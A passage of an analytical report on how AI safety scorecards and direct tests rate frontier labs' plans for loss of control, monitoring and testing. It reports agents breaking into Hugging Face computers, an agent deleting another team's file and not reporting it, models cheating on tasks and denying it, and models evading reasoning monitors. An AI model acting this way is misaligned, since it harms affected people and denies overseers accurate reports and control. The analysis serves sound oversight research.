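| Anthropic | D+ | Research agenda, no explicit strategy | Plans central records that AI will analyse | 46 |
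| OpenAI | D+ | Principles and research agenda, no explicit strategy | Runs a system that monitors coding agents | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | D | Detailed research agenda, no explicit strategy | Will add safeguards if a risk assessment calls for them | 40 |
| Meta | F | None, but has begun to address loss of control | Promises regular reports on risks from internal use | 9 |
| Z.ai | F | Says it has an internal one | Described only in its survey answers | 0 |
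| Alibaba Cloud | F | None found | None found | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral | F | None found | None found | 0 |

The three leaders have written a great deal about the subject. In 2023 Anthropic described three possible futures, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be, and listed six areas of research. Two years later Amodei set 2027 as the target for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to "reliably detect most model problems." OpenAI treats the arrival of AGI as a gradual process rather than a single event and relies on several layers of protection. Its system for monitoring coding agents reads their whole record, including their written reasoning, and alerts the company to suspicious actions.

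Google DeepMind's safety team came closest to a technical plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Under its proposal, the developer tries to train an aligned model, then secures the system around it in case the training has failed. Before release, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. For Heron, this could be an "inability" case, showing that Heron can't do the harm in question, or a "control" case, showing that the safeguards would catch it if it tried. The team concentrates on misuse and misalignment, so the paper leaves most of the institute's questions about governance unanswered. It is also a research agenda and doesn't commit the company to anything.

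The reviewers didn't explain in their published comments why Google DeepMind scored below OpenAI. Google DeepMind had published more safety papers and runs a fund that gives outside researchers $5 million to $15 million a year, whereas OpenAI had made a single commitment of $7.5 million to a similar fund. OpenAI may have scored higher because it had a working monitoring system.

The six companies graded F are very different. Meta has added loss of control to its framework and published nine relevant papers, but it got the same grade as Mistral, whose leaders sometimes dismiss the risk. Z.ai told the institute that it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days and monitors suspicious outputs as they appear. If this is true, its F partly reflects poor disclosure. The institute also criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for "complete passivity" in leaving the problem to the Chinese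 government.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic last revised its roadmap of safety goals on 19 October 2026. It thinks its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It wants central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January, and AI will search these records for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models. But its target for a broad improvement in security is 1 July 2027, which could be months too late if its systems reach that level in early 2027.

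Anthropic has made some progress on defending itself against the best-resourced attackers. In May it doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to its *Previous goals*. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had also built a tool that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which would make it harder for an attacker to substitute an altered model. It did less on the physical security that isolated networks would need.

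Anthropic did worse on its alignment goal. By 1 October, it was to check its training data against Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models should behave, and thoroughly test its own arguments that the models are aligned. It checked a sample of the data, then reasonably stopped doing so routinely because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. On 19 October it retired the goal while it considered which goals would be most effective. It has not yet set a new one, so the roadmap has no dated goal for the first item on the institute's list.

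Mowshowitz saw little in Anthropic's new policy and plans that would bind the company in any important way. Anthropic can change them at any time, so he thinks outsiders mainly have to trust the company. The roadmap still makes missed goals easier to notice, because Anthropic publishes each change and the reason for it.

### OpenAI's plan to automate the research

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve within four years the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), as Shapira noted in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left the next year, complaining that safety had become a lower priority. OpenAI's leaders replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

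OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026), and now hopes that AI will do much of the work on alignment. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company needs the help because a model has to apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike any it has seen, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of when it will do so.

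Pachocki describes two main methods of alignment training, both with known weaknesses. One is to reward behaviour that fits a written set of principles, but the model may not extend those principles to new cases. In the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, OpenAI's agents broke into computers but still refrained from manipulating people. The other is to use carefully chosen training data to give the model a generally good outlook, but later training on very hard goals may teach the model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to reach them.

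OpenAI therefore depends heavily on reading its models' written reasoning, and Pachocki says this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants automated research on alignment, and slowdowns when that research falls behind.

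This plan is circular because OpenAI would need to trust the automated researcher before it had solved the problem of making such systems trustworthy. People could avoid this problem by checking the results, which is fairly easy for an experiment they can repeat but much harder for a broad argument that the next model is safe. Anthropic faces the same difficulty because it expects AI to do much of the research behind its risk assessments. It accepts that a model good at deception could compromise those assessments.

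OpenAI has made some of its plans more concrete since June. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its earlier monitoring concentrated on internal use and the largest training runs, and left out some other work in which models used tools. The Hugging Face attack began in a capability test, so that monitoring may not have covered it. OpenAI now monitors all such tests of its stronger models, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work itself. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it also argued for requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run based on rewards continues. But it called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

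On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

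perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next words)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Perplexity would give the labs a common measure, but two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in honesty. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which perplexity doesn't measure. Constantin (2026) points out that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

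### The reviewers' case

The case for the low grades has four steps.

1. Companies are trying to build systems that people might be unable to control.
2. Losing control could be permanent, so there might be no second attempt.
3. A company should therefore have a plan that is highly likely to work before it builds such a system.
4. No company has one.

Anthropic and OpenAI broadly accept the first two steps, so the dispute is mainly about the others. To support the fourth, the reviewers criticise the methods the companies rely on. One reviewer objects to interpretability as a main strategy because "detection is not prevention" and because a tool that finds most problems will miss some.

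The slogan is less true when detection leads to action. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and should pause the work if they can't. An hour is soon enough to interrupt an attack that lasts for days, like the one on Hugging Face, but would be too late if a model needed only a few minutes to copy itself to an outside computer. The reviewer's objection is therefore strongest for fast, irreversible harms, which matter most in this domain.

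A reviewer also argued that some of the worst harms so far happened because alignment worked "too well", as when a chatbot goes along with a suicidal user or a model obeys a hacker. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which means trying to do what the user asks, from value alignment, which means acting on good principles even when the instructions are bad. He would probably call these cases failures of value alignment. The criticism counts against a company that trains only for goal alignment. It doesn't show that value alignment would be inadequate, although nobody yet knows how to produce it reliably.

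Another criticism was that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it is really doing. OpenAI responds that it tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But OpenAI told the institute that it had accidentally graded some of the reasoning in a few released models. It found no clear evidence of harm. Still, given this mistake and Pachocki's own doubts about the method, the reviewers' fourth step looks sound.

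### Must a plan be likely to work?

Companies can reply that nobody knows how to write the plan the institute wants. If Pachocki is right that a theory of generalisation probably has to wait for more powerful AI, no company could have earned an A in 2026, however hard it tried. This makes it unfair to read a D+ as proof of negligence. But the grade is meant to describe how prepared a company is, and a company can be unprepared through no fault of its own.

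The harder question is whether an unprepared company should keep developing smarter models. Pachocki's best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. That argument assumes that rivals will continue regardless of what OpenAI does, and that OpenAI's models will be aligned well enough to help. If either assumption is false, the lack of a plan is a strong reason to slow down.

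A second reply is that a company should adapt as it learns. Reading a model's reasoning became useful only after OpenAI developed models that reason in writing, so a detailed plan from 2020 could hardly have included it. Anthropic changed its mind about isolated networks in only five months. OpenAI argues in *Hello World* that empirical safety research can also inform decisions about whether the whole field should slow down.

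But adapting works only if the warnings come before the disaster and the company has said which ones would make it change course. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly specifies these warnings through its Critical threshold, which OpenAI acted on in August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. It is not yet clear whether the new version will be as specific.

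An adaptive company also usually relies on layers of protection. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and fail independently, only one action in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same trick defeats all of them, one in ten does. A model that is good at deception could make the failures overlap, so adding layers may help much less than it seems to.

Finally, companies can say that their safety research is itself preparation. The institute partly agrees, since the reviewers put the three leaders above the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders. But a count of papers can't show how close anyone is to solving the problem or whether a company uses its findings. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to more practical work. Learning that the earlier approach was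 less promising could be progress, but a count of papers wouldn't distinguish that from a year in which the approach succeeded.

### A good plan or a long document

The institute's method gives some advantage to companies that write a lot. The institute tries to summarize each document in proportion to its length and relevance, so a long strategy can take up more of what the reviewers read. An A also requires a "comprehensive" strategy. But length alone doesn't earn a good grade, since Google DeepMind wrote at length and received a D.

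Suppose Heron's developer published a one-page plan to stop training if its monitors caught fewer than 95% of planted sabotage attempts, and to have an outside evaluator publish the catch rate every month. Outsiders could tell whether the company was keeping to this plan, which they couldn't do with 100 pages of research aims. It might still be a poor plan, since planted attempts may be easier to catch than real ones. The institute gives some credit for plans that can be checked, because its scale includes measurable safeguards. But every company scored D+ or below, so the grades are little help in judging which existing plan is most likely to work.

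Anthropic's goal of matching its paid outside testers at getting past its biological-weapons filters is an example of a checkable promise. It compared its internal system with the testers on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other, usually taking a day or two rather than weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had named the test and the deadline in advance. It currently has no comparable target for alignment.

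## How far the ratings can be trusted

A scorecard can fail in the same ways as the quiz Heron's developer used. It may measure something other than what readers want to know (poor validity), or produce different scores when different people grade (poor reliability). The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's scores have both problems, but poor validity matters more to someone who wants to know how well a company tests.

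### Good testing and good paperwork

The Future of Life Institute says that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also designed its indicators around what companies disclose. For instance, companies rarely say how much they spend on protecting their models' weights, so the institute looks instead at how they assess their models' cyber risks. SaferAI's scores reflect what companies actually do even less directly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study assesses whether commitments exist, not how good they are, and that companies may not keep them.

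Two invented companies show how far the ratings can mislead. Alder spends three months testing each model. Its staff use a helpful-only version and run a laboratory trial with beginners, and they have twice delayed a release because of the results. But Alder has published no framework, and its two-page system card says only that it tested for severe risks and found them acceptable. Birch gives its model a multiple-choice quiz, makes no attempt to get past refusals, and has never changed a decision because of a result. But its system card describes the quiz in 80 pages, and its framework is full of commitments.

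The index's reviewers would find almost nothing to credit at Alder and would probably grade Birch higher. SaferAI would rate Birch far above Alder without looking at either system card. A crude formula shows why:

visible score = quality of testing × share disclosed

If Alder's testing deserves 80 out of 100 and the company discloses a quarter of it, its visible score is 20. If Birch's testing deserves 40 and the company discloses 90% of it, its visible score is 36, which is higher than Alder's even though its testing is worse. A reader could correct for this by dividing each visible score by the share disclosed, but nobody outside the companies knows that share.

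If companies report honestly, a score like this sets a lower bound on the quality of their testing. A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. SaferAI's scores don't set a lower bound, because a company can promise tests it never runs. The bound also fails when a company's report is wrong, as when Anthropic overstated the results of its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. METR discovered the overstatement through its correspondence with the company, but a rater with only the published report would have accepted the claim.

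Even a company that wants to be open will resemble Alder to some extent. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Google DeepMind told the Guardian in July 2025 that its safety work went well beyond what the ratings captured, but outsiders can't check that claim.

Cooperation with the raters may also raise a company's score. Answering the institute's survey gives reviewers more to credit, and the institute counts it as an indicator in itself. The five companies that answered the 2026 survey took the top five places in the index, averaging 1.83, while the other four averaged 0.58. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, which could also explain the gap. xAI fell three places in the edition for which it stopped answering, but it had other serious problems that year.

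### Would other reviewers give the same grades?

The index's seven reviewers weight the indicators as they see fit. The institute acknowledges that this freedom is in tension with keeping the grades consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

The reviewers' comments show that they sometimes read the same evidence differently. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had disclosed very little about how they treat whistleblowers. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation at these companies. A reviewer who treats missing information as a failure will give a lower grade than one who treats it as a clean record.

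A rough calculation shows which gaps could be due to chance. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for a company have a standard deviation of half a point. The typical error is then:

- 0.5 ÷ √4 = 0.25 points for one domain
- 0.25 ÷ √6 ≈ 0.10 points for the overall score
- 0.10 × √2 ≈ 0.14 points for the gap between two companies

A gap needs to be about twice the last figure, or 0.28, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is significant, OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind is borderline, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba is far too small. The gap needed could be larger than 0.28, because a reviewer who thinks well of a company may grade it generously in several domains at once.

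The Summer 2026 report has other slips besides the stray C+ for OpenAI. The key findings give C- as the highest grade for existential safety, but the highest in the table is D+. The summary of the method mentions eight companies and then names nine. None of these slips changes a score, but similar mistakes in the long grading sheets that the reviewers relied on would be much harder to find.

Another way to test the grades is to leave out one domain at a time. The institute publishes the domain results only as letters, so the recalculated averages are ranges. For example, Anthropic's six domain scores average 2.66, which means they add up to 15.96. Its D+ for existential safety stands for a score between 1.3 and 1.7, so the other five domains average between 2.85 and 2.93.

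| Domain left out | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |
| Risk assessment | 2.65–2.73 | 2.20–2.28 | 1.87–1.95 |
| Current harms | 2.59–2.65 | 2.28–2.34 | 1.95–2.01 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.59–2.65 | 2.20–2.28 | 1.95–2.01 |
| Existential safety | 2.85–2.93 | 2.40–2.48 | 2.15–2.21 |
| Governance | 2.53–2.59 | 2.28–2.34 | 2.01–2.07 |
| Information sharing | 2.45–2.53 | 2.14–2.20 | 1.81–1.87 |

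The three companies stay in the same order whichever domain is left out, but their letter grades can change. Without existential safety, Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B- and OpenAI from a C to a C+.

Reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, so a reader who cares mostly about testing might want to give that domain more weight. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if the domain counted for at least 57% of the total, instead of a sixth. That figure assumes OpenAI has the largest lead possible in the domain, given that both companies received a C+.

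### Why agreement is weak confirmation

The index and SaferAI both cover five companies, and they put them in nearly the same order.

| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |

For the five companies, the two scorecards agree on which company is better in nine of the ten possible pairs. Two random orderings would agree at least that well only about 4% of the time. AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, as the index does.

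The three raters' agreement is not strong confirmation, because they did not work from separate evidence. The Future of Life Institute used criteria and evidence from SaferAI for its safety frameworks domain, although its own reviewers decided the grades. For existential safety, it used AI Lab Watch's list of research papers. All three raters also rely heavily on what the companies publish, so a misleading document could fool all of them.

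Suppose a rater who reads companies' documents is right 80% of the time about which of two companies tests better. If two raters with independent evidence agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If they read the same documents and are wrong only when the documents are misleading, they will always agree, and the chance that they are right stays at 80%.

SaferAI gave Anthropic's framework about a third of the available marks, while the index's reviewers, starting from the same criteria, gave it a B-. This may be partly because the reviewers graded a later version. But the raters also seem to disagree about what counts as good enough, so the order of the companies is probably more reliable than any one company's score.

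The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, is the least similar of the four. It scores companies out of 100 for openness about matters such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. In May 2024, Meta got 60 and Mistral 55, ahead of Anthropic (51), OpenAI (49) and Google (47), but the AI Safety Index puts Meta and Mistral below the other three. Meta and Mistral did well on the Stanford index partly because they had released the weights of the models it scored, which counts as openness but removes a safeguard. In the December 2025 edition, which used new indicators, Meta fell to 31 and Mistral to 18, behind the other three. That brought the two indexes closer together, but most of the Stanford indicators have little to do with dangerous-capability testing, so they can't be used to check the other ratings on that question.

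### The raters' views and money

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and some of its indicators reward companies for agreeing with it. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. A company that opposes such a ban could lose credit even if it tests carefully.

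If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, this one would be worth a sixtieth of the overall score, or at most 0.07 points. That is small, but OpenAI missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

The institute says it chose reviewers who had relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Several are also well known for their views on AI. David Krueger initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for regulation. Concern about extreme risks probably makes reviewers stricter with every company, which would lower the grades without changing the ranking much. It could lower Mistral's grade more than others, because the company's leaders dismiss those risks.

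There is less evidence that money has distorted the index. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, yet xAI received an F. SaferAI had a more direct conflict of interest, because it helped with G42's framework and then scored it.

Money can also affect the ratings because the index gives companies credit for outside testing, and outside testers can have financial ties to those companies. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. All of this came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. It deserves credit for publishing these figures, since few readers would otherwise guess that the share was so large.

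Transluce follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard has large gaps. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The institute's latest survey asked companies about their evaluators' financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. This helps reviewers judge how independent a company's outside testing is, but they still have to rely on the company's answers.

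### Do ratings change what companies do?

A company can get a better grade by improving its testing or by improving its documents, and improving the documents usually takes less work. The index's findings on whistleblowing show that a company's practice can differ from its written policy. Reviewers credited OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta with real progress on their policies or reporting channels, but found that the records of all three, and of Alibaba, were inconsistent with their policies. They criticised Meta, for example, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what former staff can say about the company.

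Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The best evidence in AI comes from the Stanford index. Its average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, and companies disclosed information they had never published. Part of the rise came from a change in method, because companies submitted their own reports for the second edition, whereas researchers had searched for the evidence themselves for the first. The average had fallen back to about 40 by December 2025, although that edition covered different companies and used new indicators.

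Cases where a rating improved a company's testing are much harder to find. Two changes matching the index's advice came soon after its Summer 2026 edition appeared in July, but both have better explanations.

- The institute had told xAI to test for automated AI research, and in August xAI published results on such tasks. But it used them to advertise the model and compared them with no threshold.
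- The institute had told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff used a model widely. OpenAI now requires an alignment evaluation first, but the attack on Hugging Face gave it a far stronger reason.

Other changes went against the raters' advice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their promises to pause, which reviewers had wanted them to keep. Several companies have published fuller frameworks, but the institute links these to approaching legal deadlines, not to its own grades. Press coverage can have more effect than a grade. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after news reports revealed that it had made departing staff sign restrictive agreements.

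Ratings probably encourage companies to publish more, at least for a while. This has some indirect value for testing, because outsiders such as Stein-Perlman can find faults only in reports that companies publish.

### Testing the models instead

Raters can avoid relying on companies' documents by testing the models themselves. The security company Gray Swan does this in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which launched on 1 December 2026 and has results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The first two columns below show how often a jailbreak got help with a weapon in a single attempt. The last column shows how often the model cheated on ordinary tasks.

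| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

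OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A single grade for each company hides differences between models from the same developer, such as Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

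Direct tests can also reveal differences between companies with the same grade. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all got a C+ for risk assessment in the Summer 2026 index, and Google DeepMind's grade was based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A reviewer could not have learned this from a description of Google DeepMind's testing.

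Direct testers can have conflicts of interest too. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, leads the OpenAI committee that has the final say on releasing new models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's models did best on Gray Swan's cheating test. Outsiders can't easily check the results because Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data.

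That doesn't show that the results are biased, and some evidence suggests they aren't. FAR.AI also found OpenAI's safeguards strong. In November, Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 4,508 people tried to break models without knowing which ones they were attacking. An OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was again the hardest to break, and only 0.3% of attempts on it succeeded.

The results also depend on the tasks. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate may therefore reflect real improvement since the summer, easier tasks or a better ability to recognise tests, and the tracker can't show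 which.

Direct tests of released models don't show whether the developer itself tested before release, drew out the model's full ability or would have acted on a bad result. Birch could do very well on the tracker by buying excellent filters, even though it had no idea what its model could do without them. The tracker's four categories of catastrophic risk are chemical weapons, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, with none for cyberattack or automated AI research. It also covers only models that outsiders can use, so it would never have included the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not intend to release.
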